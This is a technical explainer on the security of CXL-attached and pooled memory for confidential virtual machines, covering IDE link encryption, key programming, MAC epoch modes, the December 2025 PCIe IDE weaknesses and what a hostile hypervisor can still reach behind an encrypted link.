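# CXL security protocols for confidential expanded and pooled memory

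## CXL memory and confidential virtual machines

Compute Express Link (CXL) is an open standard for connecting a processor to memory and accelerators over the wiring of PCI Express (PCIe), the bus that servers use for network cards and disks. CXL lets a processor read and write memory on an attached device with ordinary load and store instructions, much as it does with memory on its own board. In a confidential virtual machine (confidential VM), the hardware protects the machine's memory and processor state from both the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines on a server) and the cloud company that controls it.

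CXL memory is a poor fit for confidential VMs because a confidential VM gets its security from the processor chip, while CXL moves data onto separate hardware that several servers sometimes share. Two protocols in the CXL standard address this problem. Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), from 2020, encrypts the link between processor and device. The TEE Security Protocol (TSP), from 2023, adds the device to the components that a confidential VM relies on. A TEE, or trusted execution environment, is the hardware-protected setting in which such a VM runs. Some documents call the same protocol "Trusted Security Protocol".

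### Why servers attach memory over CXL

Processors cannot add memory channels fast enough to keep up with demand for memory, largely because each channel needs so many pins. *An Introduction to the Compute Express Link (CXL) Interconnect* (Das Sharma, Blankenship and Berger, 2023) reports that a DDR5-6400 memory channel carries about 50 GB/s over roughly 200 signal pins, while a sixteen-lane PCIe 5.0 link carries 64 GB/s in each direction over 64 pins. Plain PCIe could not replace a memory channel, however, because the hardware does not keep a processor's cached copies of a PCIe device's memory consistent. CXL adds hardware support for this.

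CXL can also recover wasted memory. When all of a server's cores are busy, some of its DRAM may be stranded, meaning that it sits idle and no neighbouring server can borrow it. In *CXL-ClusterSim*, Goswami, Babaie and colleagues (2026) cite a Microsoft figure of up to 25% of DRAM capacity stranded on Azure servers. They list AI training and inference, which use hundreds of gigabytes to terabytes of DRAM, among the reasons for over-buying. Storing model weights and the KV caches of language models is now an important use of CXL memory. In *Vistara for Hyperscale Efficiency*, Meta's engineers Gholkar and Al Maruf (2026) gave further reasons to use CXL memory: memory is the bottleneck on 43% of servers, and DRAM that lasts 10 to 14 years is retired with its server after 5 to 7. They also conceded that, six years in, there were few reports of CXL running at scale.

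Intel donated the first specification in March 2019 and founded the CXL Consortium with eight other companies. CXL 1.0 and 1.1 (2019) cover devices inside one machine. CXL 2.0 (2020) added switches and pooling, and CXL 3.0 (2022) added larger fabrics and memory that several hosts use at once. According to *Proxics* (2026), almost all existing CXL memory devices use version 1.1 or 2.0, which both predate TSP.

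### Sub-protocols, device types and address decoders

Three sub-protocols run over a CXL link. CXL.io is close to ordinary PCIe; the host uses it to find and configure the device, and every device must support it. CXL.cache lets a device keep copies of the host's memory in its own cache. CXL.mem lets the host load from and store to memory on the device. The link carries all of this traffic in fixed-size units called flits. A 68-byte flit has a 64-byte payload, which is one cache line, and CXL 3.0 added a 256-byte format.

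The standard sorts devices by the sub-protocols they support. Type 1 devices, such as smart network cards, use CXL.io and CXL.cache. Type 2 devices are accelerators with their own memory, such as GPUs, and use CXL.io, CXL.cache and CXL.mem. Type 3 devices, commonly called CXL memory expanders, use only CXL.io and CXL.mem. They offer memory to the host but do not cache the host's memory.

Either the host or the device must track which caches hold a copy of a line in device memory. With HDM-H, a type of host-managed device memory (HDM), the host tracks the copies and the device only stores data. With HDM-DB, introduced in CXL 3.0, the device tracks them and can send the host a "back-invalidate" message that makes it give up its copy. Das Sharma and colleagues note that an HDM-H device may store two extra bits with each cache line for the host to use, possibly for security attributes.

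Device memory appears in the host's physical address map, and registers called decoders route each request. The Linux kernel documentation's *CXL Driver Operation* distinguishes root decoders, which choose a host bridge (a CXL port complex on the processor); switch decoders, which choose a port further down; and endpoint decoders in the device. Root and switch decoders pass on the host's address unchanged, and the endpoint decoder translates it into a device address.

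Suppose memory is striped in 256-byte pieces across sixteen devices, four behind each of four host bridges. For an address *A*, counted from the start of the region, the bridge is (*A* / 256) mod 4 and the device behind it is (*A* / 1024) mod 4, with divisions rounded down and numbering from zero. An address 5,376 bytes in goes to bridge 1, device 1. That device needs the layout of the whole set of sixteen to calculate that the request belongs at byte 256 of its own share. In *Analyzing the security implications of the CXL.mem protocol*, Boje (2025) points out that the host never checks this last step, and built a device that deliberately got it wrong.

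### Four ways to attach the memory

In direct expansion, each CXL memory device serves a single host. The test machine in *CXLAimPod* (2025) had 128 GB of ordinary DDR5, and two expanders of 256 GB and 512 GB added another 768 GB. The operating system lists this memory as a NUMA node without processors.

A multi-headed device has several ports, each cabled directly to a different host. For example, a 1 TB device with four ports could give each of four hosts 256 GB. If one host becomes idle, an operator can move half of its share to a busier one. Because there is no switch on the path, Das Sharma and colleagues estimate the same latency as for a device with a single host.

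A switched pool puts a CXL switch between hosts and devices. Under CXL 2.0, a device can divide its memory into up to 16 logical devices, each serving a different host. The switch, not the host, adds the logical device number to each request, based on the port where the request arrived, so the separation between hosts depends on the switch as well as on the memory device. A fabric manager, which may be software on a host or firmware in the switch, assigns logical devices to hosts. When host A finishes a large job, the fabric manager can unbind logical device 3 from A and bind it to B without rebooting either machine. It can also force the removal if A does not release the device.

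Multi-headed devices and switches both allow pooling, in which each piece of memory belongs to at most one host at a time. Sharing lets several hosts use the same piece at once. In an example from Das Sharma and colleagues, hosts 1 and 3 each hold a read-only copy of cache line X, and the memory device lists both hosts in its directory. Host 4 then asks for exclusive ownership. The device sends back-invalidate messages to hosts 1 and 3, waits until both confirm that they have dropped their copies, records host 4 as owner and only then sends the data. For a confidential VM, pooling raises the question of what the previous or next host can read, and sharing adds the harder question of how the same protection can cover several machines at once.

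### One load, from core to DRAM chip and back

When a core loads data from a directly attached Type 3 device with no encryption on the path, it first checks its caches. If every level misses, the processor's address decoder matches the address to a CXL range and sends the request to the CXL port in the root complex. The port packs the request into a flit and transmits it. If the cable is long, a retimer along the way receives the signal and transmits a fresh copy. In the device, the CXL controller unpacks the flit, translates the address and queues the request. An internal bus then carries the request to the device's memory controller, which issues the commands to the DRAM chip.

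Up to this point, only an address has left the processor. The data then returns unencrypted through each component on the path: the DRAM chip, the wires to the device's memory controller, that controller, the internal bus, the CXL controller, the link and any switch or retimer, the processor's CXL port, the caches, and a register in the core. For a load from local memory, the only components outside the processor that handle the data are the memory module and the bus to it. Stores expose data to the same components, but often some time after the store instruction executes, because a written line usually leaves the processor only when the cache evicts it.

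The detour adds latency. Liu, Hadian and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic CXL Memory Characterization and Performance Analysis at Scale*, measured the latency of four commercial and prototype expanders on recent Intel servers. Boje measured that of a home-built expander, and *A Photonic-CXL Memory Appliance for Scalable KV Cache Management in LLM Inference* (2026) cites a figure for Beluga, a switched CXL 2.0 pool.

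| Memory | Average latency | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Local DRAM, three servers | 111–117 ns | Liu and colleagues |
| Three expanders with purpose-built controller chips | 214–271 ns | Liu and colleagues |
| One expander built on a programmable chip (FPGA) | 394 ns | Liu and colleagues |
| Boje's FPGA device (local DRAM on the same host: 166 ns) | 421 ns | Boje |
| Switched pool (Beluga) | 800–900 ns | *A Photonic-CXL Memory Appliance for Scalable KV Cache Management in LLM Inference* |

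The rows are only roughly comparable because the methods differ, but accessing a directly attached expander takes about twice as long as accessing local DRAM, and a switch can add several hundred nanoseconds more. The 2023 estimates by Das Sharma and colleagues, 170 ns for a direct device and 250 ns through a switch, look optimistic compared with these measurements. Averages also obscure the slowest accesses. On two of the four devices that Liu and colleagues tested, the slowest one in a thousand accesses took up to about 160 ns longer than the median, compared with 45 ns for local memory. Any encryption or checking on the CXL path would add to a delay that users already notice.

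### What a confidential VM protects, and from whom

On an ordinary cloud server, the hypervisor can read and change everything in a customer's virtual machine. Confidential VMs prevent this. They protect a whole guest operating system, rather than selected parts of an application as older enclave designs do, so existing software can run in them without a rewrite. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) lists AMD SEV-SNP, Intel TDX, Arm CCA and Hygon CSV as hardware that supports them.

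*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes AMD's design for confidential virtual machines, which assumes an attacker with full control of the hypervisor. This attacker can read and write any memory on the host, choose which physical pages a guest gets, pause or copy the guest, and control its I/O devices. Against this attacker, SEV-SNP is meant to keep the guest's memory and registers unreadable, prevent undetected tampering, and let the guest prove what software it started with. It does not guarantee that the guest will keep running, since the operator can always switch it off, and it does not rule out leaks through timing and shared caches.

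The trusted computing base (TCB) is every component that must behave correctly for the protection to hold. For SEV-SNP, it includes the processor die, with its cores, caches and memory controllers; the AMD Secure Processor, a small separate core that manages keys; AMD's firmware and key handling; and the guest's own code. DRAM, the memory bus, attached devices, the host operating system and other tenants are outside the TCB. On Intel processors, the TDX Module helps set up the protected guest, and *Performance Study of Serverless Workloads in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) likewise treats the host, the hypervisor and the surrounding infrastructure as untrusted.

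This model distrusts the cloud company as operator of the hypervisor but trusts it not to open the machine and attack the hardware, an awkward assumption that Asad and colleagues openly acknowledge. Intel likewise excludes memory-bus interposers, which are boards inserted between a processor and its memory, from the attacks its memory encryption is meant to defend against. Excluding physical attacks may be tolerable for a module inside a locked server, but it is much less so for a memory pool in a separate chassis, connected by cable and shared with other customers' servers.

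### Encryption of local memory

Data in an AMD processor's caches is plaintext. An AES engine in the on-die memory controller encrypts each line as it is written to DRAM and decrypts it when it is read back. Every guest has its own key, which the Secure Processor generates and the hypervisor never holds. Each memory request carries a tag identifying the guest, which the memory controller uses to select the key. The encryption also depends on the physical address, so identical data at two addresses produces different ciphertext, and an attacker gains nothing by copying an encrypted block to another address. However, identical data written twice to the same address produces the same ciphertext, which has let researchers infer what a guest was doing from the pattern of its writes. Current AMD parts can hide the ciphertext from the hypervisor.

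Encryption alone would not stop the hypervisor from swapping one page for another, because the hypervisor controls the page tables. SEV-SNP therefore keeps a table that records, for each 4 KB page of physical memory, which guest owns the page and the guest address where it belongs. The processor checks the page's entry when a guest uses private memory and raises a fault if it doesn't match.

Requests for CXL memory leave the processor through the CXL port rather than a local memory channel. Processor makers therefore have to decide whether to encrypt data on that path too or leave encryption to the device.

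### Attestation and freshness

Remote attestation lets a customer who rents a VM check that it is confidential. The processor measures (hashes) the software that the guest starts with and signs a report, using a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The report can also cover the platform's identity, configuration and firmware version, along with a random number from the customer that prevents an old report from being reused. The customer checks the signature and compares the contents with a policy.

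An attestation report identifies the guest image. A report on an image with a backdoor is still valid, so the customer has to know which measurements to trust. The signing key must also stay secret. On first-generation SEV-SNP parts, researchers chained firmware flaws to extract the secret from which the key is derived, which made it possible to forge reports.

A report about the processor and the guest does not prove that a separate memory device is genuine. For devices, the industry uses the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), which lets a host authenticate a device through its certificate, read signed measurements of its firmware and open an encrypted session with it. AMD relies on SPDM when it admits a PCIe device to a confidential VM.

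Freshness is the guarantee that a read returns the latest value written, not an older valid one. Suppose a VM keeps a count of failed login attempts. An attacker copies the encrypted line while the count is zero, waits until it reaches five, and puts the old line back. The key and address still match, so the line decrypts to zero. *YAVIN* (2026) notes that AES-XTS, the usual mode for memory encryption, provides confidentiality but neither integrity nor replay protection. SEV-SNP's page table prevents the hypervisor from carrying out this attack in software. But the table records who owns each page, not what it contains, so it doesn't detect changes made to the DRAM from outside the processor.

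A full defence exists, but it adds memory traffic. *Toleo* (Dong, Rosenblum and Narayanasamy, 2024) describes the standard method, in which the processor keeps a version number for each cache block and protects the numbers with a Merkle tree, a hierarchy of hashes whose top value stays on the chip. To verify one block, the processor may have to fetch hashes all the way up the tree. A terabyte holds about 17 billion blocks of 64 bytes, so a tree in which each node covers eight below it would need about twelve levels. According to the paper, the extra traffic is why existing schemes of this kind protect only a few megabytes.

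A CXL memory device is well placed to carry out a replay attack because it stores the old values and serves every read. It also translates addresses where the host cannot see it, and in a pool it is controlled by a fabric manager that the VM's owner does not control. Asad and colleagues place attached devices outside SEV-SNP's trust boundary. What conditions must hold before a confidential VM may keep its data on such a device?

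## 2020–2022: encrypting the link between processor and memory device

The first condition is that nobody with access to the cable can read or change what crosses it. CXL 1.0 and 1.1 did not meet this condition, so an attacker with an interposer could record or alter everything on the link. Rudoff's *Compute Express Link (CXL) 3.0* lists link encryption only from CXL 2.0 onwards in its table of features by version.

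CXL 2.0 added Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) in November 2020. According to the press release, reprinted by TechPowerUp (2020), IDE would provide confidentiality, integrity and replay protection for data on the link. Slides from the CXL Consortium (2020) show that CXL.io uses the PCIe version of IDE, while cache and memory traffic uses a similar scheme specific to CXL. CXL.cache and CXL.mem share this scheme, called CXL.cachemem IDE, because their messages can travel in the same flit. On a Type 3 device, which has no cache traffic, it protects only CXL.mem.

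### The attacker on the cable

*Compute Express Link (CXL) Link-level Integrity and Data Encryption (CXL IDE)*, by Intel engineers Makaram and Harriman (2021), sets out the threat model. The attacker has physical access to the link and can use an interposer to read, modify, inject or replay traffic, or swap a trusted device for an untrusted one. The trusted computing base consists of the encryption blocks in the processor's root port and in the device, any CXL switch on the path, and the agent that sets up the keys. Denial of service is out of scope because anyone who can reach a cable can also cut it.

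IDE's threat model is nearly the reverse of SEV-SNP's, which excludes hardware attacks. Whether IDE also protects against the hypervisor depends on who sets up the keys, because a hypervisor that sets them up has access to them.

### Cipher, counter and checksum

IDE uses AES-GCM, a way of running the AES cipher that encrypts data and produces an authentication code for it. The transmitter and receiver share a 256-bit key and use the same sequence of counter values. AES generates a stream of pseudorandom bits from the key and counter, and the transmitter combines this stream with the plaintext bit by bit. The transmitter then calculates a 96-bit message authentication code (MAC) over the ciphertext and any bits it left unencrypted. The receiver repeats the calculation and compares its result with the MAC it received. An attacker without the key can only guess the MAC, with a 1 in 2⁹⁶ chance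 of being right.

The transmitter encrypts all of a 68-byte flit except 32 bits of header. The MAC covers those bits, so an attacker can read them but cannot change them undetected. The encrypted portion includes the memory addresses in requests. PCIe IDE, and therefore CXL.io, encrypts the data in a packet but leaves the whole header readable, including the address. Encrypting addresses is useful for memory traffic because a sequence of addresses can reveal a good deal about what a program is doing, even when the data is unreadable.

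IDE does not protect control flits, which manage the link itself, or the link's ordinary error-detecting checksum (CRC). The transmitter calculates the CRC over the encrypted flit, and the receiver checks it before decrypting. If noise on the line has damaged a flit, the link sends it again, and the damaged copy never reaches IDE. The CRC uses no key, so it does not stop an attacker, who can alter a flit and calculate a new CRC to match.

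A second checksum detects faults inside the encryption hardware. For example, a stray particle could flip a bit in the transmitter's AES engine and make it produce wrong ciphertext. The transmitter would then calculate a correct MAC over that ciphertext, and the receiver would accept the flit and decrypt it to wrong data. Both sides therefore calculate a 32-bit CRC over the plaintext, called the PCRC, and feed it into the MAC. If the two plaintexts differ, the MACs differ too. The PCRC never crosses the link as a separate field, so it uses no bandwidth.

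CXL.cachemem IDE uses a counter to protect against replay. AES-GCM needs a 96-bit initialization vector for each message, which here consists of a fixed 4-bit identifier, 28 zero bits and a 64-bit counter. Each direction of the link has its own key and counter. The sender and receiver keep separate copies of the counter, add one for every MAC, and never transmit it. If an attacker records a group of flits and replays it later, the receiver's counter has already advanced, so the old MAC no longer matches. Dropping or swapping groups of flits also causes a mismatch.

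AES-GCM is unsafe if the same key and counter value ever encrypt two different messages. The 64-bit counter would take more than two thousand years to run out, even at the fastest rate that the epoch lengths below allow.

### MAC epochs

IDE calculates one MAC over a run of consecutive flits, called a MAC epoch. A 68-byte flit has four 16-byte slots for messages and data, and a MAC fills one of them, so a MAC in every flit would take up a quarter of the link's slots. The transmitter sends the MAC after the epoch ends, in the first header slot it can use and no later than the sixth protocol flit that follows. Flits from the next epoch therefore often arrive while the receiver is still waiting for the previous epoch's MAC.

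The receiver treats a late MAC as a security failure. The CXL Consortium's *Errata for the Compute Express Link Specification Revision 3.2* (2025) list the error codes, including those for a MAC that does not arrive within six flits, a MAC that arrives when no epoch is running, and data that follows too soon after a key change.

When traffic is light, the transmitter may run out of flits to send before an epoch is complete. If the epoch length is five flits and the host sends only three, the receiver cannot check them. The transmitter can end the epoch early by sending a truncated MAC, a control flit called IDE.TMAC that covers just those three. It must then send a set number of idle flits before any new data.

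When a MAC check fails, the receiver drops the flits, logs the error and discards all further IDE traffic until someone resets the link. The device must erase its plaintext or block access to it, and the reset clears the keys. One altered bit on the cable to a memory expander can therefore make every virtual machine on the host lose whatever data it had stored on the expander. The designers accepted this when they put denial of service out of scope.

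### Containment mode and skid mode

In containment mode, the receiver holds flits back until the whole epoch has passed the MAC check, so this mode uses short epochs to limit the wait. In skid mode, the receiver decrypts and releases each flit on arrival and finds out only later whether it was genuine. Since flits don't wait for the check, the sender can use longer epochs and send fewer MACs.

Makaram and Harriman give epoch lengths of 5 flits for containment mode and 128 for skid mode, which apply to 68-byte flits. For the 256-byte flits of CXL 3.0, *The Evolution of CXL.CacheMem IDE* (ShuWang, 2025), a blog post for the chip-design software company Cadence, gives 2 and 32.

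The number of bytes in an epoch is its length in flits multiplied by the flit size. Dividing that by the link's bandwidth gives the epoch's duration. At full speed, a sixteen-lane CXL 2.0 link with 68-byte flits carries 64 GB/s in each direction. According to a CXL Consortium white paper (2023), CXL 3.0 carries 256 GB/s in both directions combined, or 128 GB/s each way.

| Flit size | Mode | Flits per epoch | Bytes per epoch | Time on the link |
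|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68 bytes | Containment | 5 | 340 | 5.3 ns |
| 68 bytes | Skid | 128 | 8,704 | 136 ns |
| 256 bytes | Containment | 2 | 512 | 4 ns |
| 256 bytes | Skid | 32 | 8,192 | 64 ns |

In skid mode, a receiver can release about 8.7 kB of data with small flits, or 8.2 kB with large ones, before checking any of it. The rules allow the MAC to arrive up to six flits late. If that limit applies to both formats, the window can grow to about 9.1 kB and 142 ns with small flits, and to about 9.7 kB and 76 ns with large ones.

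Only the byte counts are upper limits, because an epoch is measured in flits rather than time. At a tenth of full speed, 128 flits take 1.4 microseconds, though the transmitter may choose to truncate the epoch. An interposer might extend the window further by holding back traffic behind an altered flit, because the limit on a late MAC is also set in flits.

AES-GCM encrypts data by flipping bits according to a secret pattern, so an attacker who flips one bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the plaintext, without knowing the key or the data. For example, when a confidential VM loads a value from CXL memory that determines whether a login succeeds, an attacker could flip the relevant bit and correct the CRC. In containment mode, the MAC check fails and the value never reaches the core. In skid mode, the core has the wrong value for 136 ns, around 400 clock cycles at 3 GHz, which is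 long enough to take the wrong branch and write something to a page that the hypervisor can read. In traffic from the processor to the device, a flipped address bit could make the device overwrite the wrong cache line.

The attack is difficult because the attacker can read neither addresses nor data and must work out from timing alone which flit to alter. Each attempt also causes an integrity error and brings down the link, so the attacker cannot experiment unnoticed. IDE in skid mode keeps data confidential from a passive eavesdropper and detects any change, but something may act on the altered flit before the change is detected.

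In *Questions from the “Compute Express Link (CXL) Link-level Integrity and Data Encryption” Webinar*, Makaram and Harriman agree with a listener that skid mode carries an additional security risk, and they advise designers to weigh it against their latency and bandwidth needs. Soni (2023), also writing for Cadence, says in *Verification of Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) for CXL Devices* that the two directions of a link can run in different modes. Containment mode looks like the right choice for a confidential VM that has to withstand an attacker with an interposer, and the only argument against it is its effect on performance.

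### Latency and bandwidth

The published estimates of that overhead come from companies with a stake in the result, and none is reported as a measurement on a running server. Makaram and Harriman say that skid mode has little or no effect on latency and that containment mode adds some, but they don't say how much. Soni calls the overhead of skid mode near zero.

The only concrete number comes from an article in Semiconductor Engineering by Rambus, which sells CXL controller designs. Rambus says a standard AES-GCM engine running at 1 GHz adds at least 14 ns, which could raise latency by 40% or more. It also says its own CXL 2.0 controller with IDE adds no latency, a vendor claim that warrants caution. If 14 ns is 40%, the baseline is only 35 ns, far below the 214–271 ns that Liu and colleagues measured for a complete access to an expander, so the percentage must refer to a small part of the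 path. The 14 ns is 5–7% of the complete access, or about twice that if the request and the reply each incur it.

The epoch lengths give a rough estimate of the latency that containment adds. On a busy link with 68-byte flits, the first flit of an epoch waits roughly 5 to 12 ns for the remaining flits and then the MAC to arrive. Checking the MAC takes additional time.

With 68-byte flits, containment mode uses one slot in 20 for MACs, or 5% of bandwidth, and skid mode uses one in 512, or 0.2%. A 256-byte flit has 15 slots, so containment mode uses one in 30 (3.3%) and skid mode one in 480 (0.2%). When traffic comes in bursts, idle flits after truncated MACs add to this overhead. On these estimates, the overhead of containment mode is acceptable for most uses of CXL memory, though an independent laboratory's measurements would be better evidence.

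### Setting up the keys

Both ends of a link need the same keys before encryption can start, so the keys have to reach the device over a link that is not yet encrypted. The procedure below follows a description by Narasimha Babu GVL of the chip-design company Synopsys on the CXL Consortium's blog, with details from Makaram and Harriman and from the errata.

1. Host software opens an SPDM session with the device through a mailbox that it reaches over CXL.io. The device has to sign a random number with its private key, which is meant to expose a swapped device.
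2. The host sends a message called CXL_QUERY, which asks what kind of IDE the port supports, and compares the answer with the capability registers that the port shows to ordinary software. If the two disagree, the host stops.
3. With CXL_KEY_PROG messages, the host loads a key and a starting counter value for each direction. The SPDM session encrypts these messages, so the keys never cross the cable in the clear. They wait in "pending" registers.
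4. The host sets the number of idle flits that must follow a key change or a truncated MAC. It can also switch off the PCRC, which is on by default.
5. The host sends CXL_K_SET_GO. Each transmitter then sends a control flit called IDE.Start, and protects everything after it with the new key.

The receiver enforces the order. It reports a security error if IDE.Start arrives in the middle of an epoch or when the host has not loaded new keys since the last start or reset. It also reports one if a key-management message comes through a different SPDM session. The new-key rule matters because IDE does not authenticate control flits, so an attacker might otherwise inject an IDE.Start and make the receiver reuse an old key with an old counter.

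The reliability of step 1 depends on the host's list of trusted certificates. When Makaram and Harriman answered questions on the design, PCIe and CXL devices had no common certificate authority. Each manufacturer issued its own certificates, some of them self-signed, and data centre operators had to collect them. Encrypted links also make it harder for engineers to debug a bus with a logic analyser. Makaram and Harriman mention two remedies: keys agreed in advance for debugging, and a mechanism for passing live keys to the analyser. Either one would have to be disabled in production.

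Hosts can replace keys without stopping traffic. The host loads new keys into the pending registers while the link keeps using the old ones. The switch must happen between two epochs because all the flits covered by a MAC share one key and one counter value. The MAC for the last epoch under the old key may arrive after the first flits under the new key, and the receiver checks that MAC with the old key. The idle flits after IDE.Start give the receiver time to switch keys.

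The CXL Consortium's *Compliance chapter additions for TSP* (2023) include a test of this procedure. The tester starts memory traffic, loads new keys at both ends, sends CXL_K_SET_GO to the receiving side, waits for confirmation, and then sends it to the transmitting side. A device passes if traffic continues without interruption and the IDE registers show no error. If the transmitter switched first, it could send flits that the receiver was not ready to decrypt.

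IDE is optional, and a link can support it for CXL.io but not CXL.cachemem, or the reverse. Makaram and Harriman leave policy enforcement to each device and host, so a device that needs IDE must check that it is running before handling secrets and must leave its secure mode if IDE stops. CXL 2.0 has no rule tying IDE or these checks to a particular virtual machine. The TEE Security Protocol of 2023 left IDE optional.

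### Changes in CXL 3.0

CXL 3.0 (2022) kept the cipher, the key size and the MAC size, and the transmitter still authenticates four bytes of each flit without encrypting them. Most of the changes follow from the larger flit. Epochs contain fewer flits, and separate registers hold the delays for each flit size. In 256-byte flits, a normal MAC no longer occupies a special header slot in a data flit but is sent as a control message, IDE.MAC, which can share its flit with data. CXL 3.0 also defined more error codes.

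The only new function is an orderly way to turn encryption off. The transmitter sends a control flit called IDE.Stop and then sends its later flits unprotected. The receiver completes the checks for the current epoch before it stops decrypting.

One table in the first published text reversed a rule, allowing data to follow a truncated MAC in the same flit but not a normal MAC. A designer who followed it in containment mode would have used a whole flit for the MAC after every two flits of data, losing a third of the link's bandwidth. The CXL Consortium's *Errata for the Compute Express Link Specification Revision 3.0* (2023) corrected the table. Years later, the errata for revision 3.2 corrected the byte positions of the starting counter value in the key-programming message. If two manufacturers had read those positions differently, their products could have used different counters and rejected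 each other's traffic.

Revision 3.2 also lets a device extend IDE to one kind of control message, the "poison" message, which marks data already in transit as corrupt. The same errata specify which error a device must report if a protected poison message arrives too early.

### Plaintext at the switch and in the device

CXL.cachemem IDE protects one link at a time. If a switch stands between host and device, the root port and the switch share one set of keys, and the switch and the device share another. The switch decrypts each flit, routes it and encrypts it again. In between, it holds in plaintext the addresses and data of every host connected to it, which is why Makaram and Harriman count the switch in the TCB. A retimer only passes on ciphertext.

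CXL.io traffic can pass through a switch without being decrypted. It uses PCIe IDE, which offers "selective streams", in which the two endpoints share a key and the switch forwards the encrypted packet. This works because a PCIe packet travels as a unit and its unencrypted header contains the destination. CXL.cachemem cannot do the same because one MAC covers many flits, whose messages may be going to different devices, so no single device would receive everything it needed to check the MAC. The designers could have given each flit its own MAC, but judged the loss of bandwidth too great.

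Pooling further complicates link encryption. On a multi-headed device, each host has its own link and keys, and the device's designer must decide whether some links may run IDE while others do not. When a device behind a switch is divided into logical devices, the traffic of all its hosts crosses the device's single link under the same key, so encryption on that link does not separate one host from another.

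The protection also ends at the device's port. The device decrypts each write as it arrives, and IDE does not protect the data on the internal bus, in the memory controller or in the DRAM. An attacker who removes the memory modules from an expander can read them unless some other mechanism has encrypted their contents. IDE rejects an old flit replayed on the link, but if the device fetches an old value from its DRAM and sends it in a new flit, the counter and MAC are correct and the host accepts it.

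### The PCIe IDE weaknesses of December 2025

In December 2025 the PCI Special Interest Group (PCI-SIG), which maintains the PCIe standard, disclosed three weaknesses in the specification of PCIe IDE. Four Intel employees had found them. The CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification* (2025) and AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues* (2025) describe them:

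- Forbidden IDE Reordering (CVE-2025-9612): an attacker can reorder or replay encrypted packets without the receiver noticing, so that it processes stale data.
- Completion Timeout Redirection (CVE-2025-9613): a request times out, and the requester reuses its tag, the number that matches replies to requests. A late reply to the old request can then count as the answer to the new one, possibly in a different security context.
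- Delayed Posted Redirection (CVE-2025-9614): when a device moves from one owner to another, a delayed write from the old owner can take effect under the new one.

All three have low severity scores, 1.8 out of 10 on the current scale, because an attacker needs physical access or high privileges. The low scores are less reassuring for confidential VMs than for ordinary servers, since Intel's advisory (2025) describes the attacker as system software with a privileged user, and a hostile hypervisor fits that description. According to PCI-SIG's statement, which The Hacker News (2025) quotes, the flaws could let an adversary breach the isolation between trusted execution environments on systems that combine IDE with TDISP, the PCIe protocol for assigning a device to a confidential VM.

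Intel listed its Xeon 6 processors with performance cores as affected, and AMD listed its EPYC 9005 series as possibly affected. Nvidia and Dell reported that their products were not affected. The status of 19 of the 25 organisations on CERT's list was unknown when the note came out. PCI-SIG drafted a change to the specification to address reordering. Intel attributes the other two weaknesses to gaps in TDISP, which new implementation guidance addresses.

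None of these advisories covers CXL, so whether the weaknesses extend to CXL memory has to be inferred from its design. They almost certainly extend to CXL.io, because it uses PCIe IDE unchanged. CXL.mem differs on each of the three points.

PCIe lets some kinds of packet overtake others, and PCIe IDE keeps a separate counter for each kind, so an attacker can change the order between kinds without causing a mismatch in any counter. CXL.cachemem IDE has a single counter for each direction of the link, and its flits arrive in the order they were sent, so any reordering makes the MAC check fail.

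The timeout attack requires one reply to arrive late while other traffic goes ahead. CXL.mem requests also have tags, and careless tag reuse could cause similar confusion. But an attacker on the cable cannot delay one reply and let later ones through, again because all flits share one sequence. A malicious switch or device could, but both are inside IDE's trust boundary.

The third weakness arises when a PCIe device is reassigned and the host re-keys its stream. CXL.cachemem has no per-VM streams. Its keys belong to the link and stay the same whichever VM is using the memory.

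The three weaknesses as described therefore affect CXL.io but not CXL.mem. This conclusion is inferred from the structure of the two protocols, and neither PCI-SIG nor the processor makers have confirmed it in their advisories. The affected products also support it. Intel's flaw concerns TDX Connect, its feature for attaching devices to confidential VMs, and Intel's architecture document (2023) limits the feature's first generation to PCIe devices and excludes advanced CXL features.

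The PCIe flaws could still affect the CXL.cachemem connection indirectly. Host software configures a CXL memory device over CXL.io, and Makaram and Harriman warn that changing those settings will probably affect that connection too. The keys are safe from these flaws because the SPDM session encrypts them separately. The registers that map addresses to memory have no such extra encryption in CXL 2.0, and an attacker who controls the hypervisor can write to them without breaking any encryption.

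## 2022–2023: what link encryption left exposed, and the threat model that followed

A confidential VM must be protected from the hypervisor, which doesn't need to tap the cable to a memory device because its own requests travel over the encrypted link. "IDE is just protecting the connection," Makaram and Harriman told listeners, adding that both ends need their own security policies. CXL 3.0, published in August 2022, still had no such policy for a confidential VM's memory.

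### What a hypervisor can do behind an encrypted link

Suppose a confidential VM stores a password on a CXL expander. IDE protects the link, but neither the processor nor the device encrypts stored data. The hypervisor can map the password's address in its own page tables and issue an ordinary load. The processor's CXL port encrypts the request, the device decrypts it and returns the data, and the hypervisor receives the password even though IDE has worked as designed.

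The processor could block the load before it leaves the chip, but protections built for local memory do not necessarily do this. Bertani, Caraccio and colleagues explain in *Confidential Computing* (2025) that SEV-SNP checks its page-ownership table when the hypervisor writes to memory but not when it reads. AMD could leave reads unchecked because local memory is encrypted and the hypervisor gets only ciphertext. On a CXL path without that encryption, the same read would return plaintext.

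Even a processor that checked every read could check only the host address, and the hypervisor controls which device memory that address maps to. The hypervisor can reprogram the device's decoder so that an address it owns points to the line with the password. Boje describes a lock bit that freezes the start and size of a device's memory ranges. But the host's firmware or software sets this bit, so a confidential VM cannot tell whether the ranges were correct when the host froze them.

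In slides from 2023, Warner pointed out that CXL also did not define any encryption for stored data, and asked whether tenants' data can be seen on decommissioned modules. The question matters more for persistent memory, which keeps its contents without power.

### What engineers found missing

The device cannot block the hypervisor's load because it cannot distinguish it from a load by the confidential VM. In *CXL Confidential Computing*, presented at the 2022 Linux Plumbers Conference, Google engineer Jérôme Glisse attributed this to how little information a CXL message carries. Each message concerns one 64-byte cache line, so every extra field uses bandwidth, and the designers limited the fields to an operation code, a physical address and a few ancillary bits. PCIe lets a host divide a device into virtual functions, assign each one to a different VM and distinguish their traffic, but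 CXL.mem had no equivalent.

Glisse also objected that CXL uses physical addresses and so bypasses the IOMMU, the unit that limits which parts of host memory a device can reach. Doerfling (2025), in *Analyzing the Security Implications of the CXL.cache Protocol*, confirmed the bypass for CXL.cache requests. The bypass matters less for a memory expander, which has no CXL.cache and so cannot use it to read the host's memory. But Glisse concluded that, without a central checkpoint, each device has to control access to its own memory, and this does apply to expanders.

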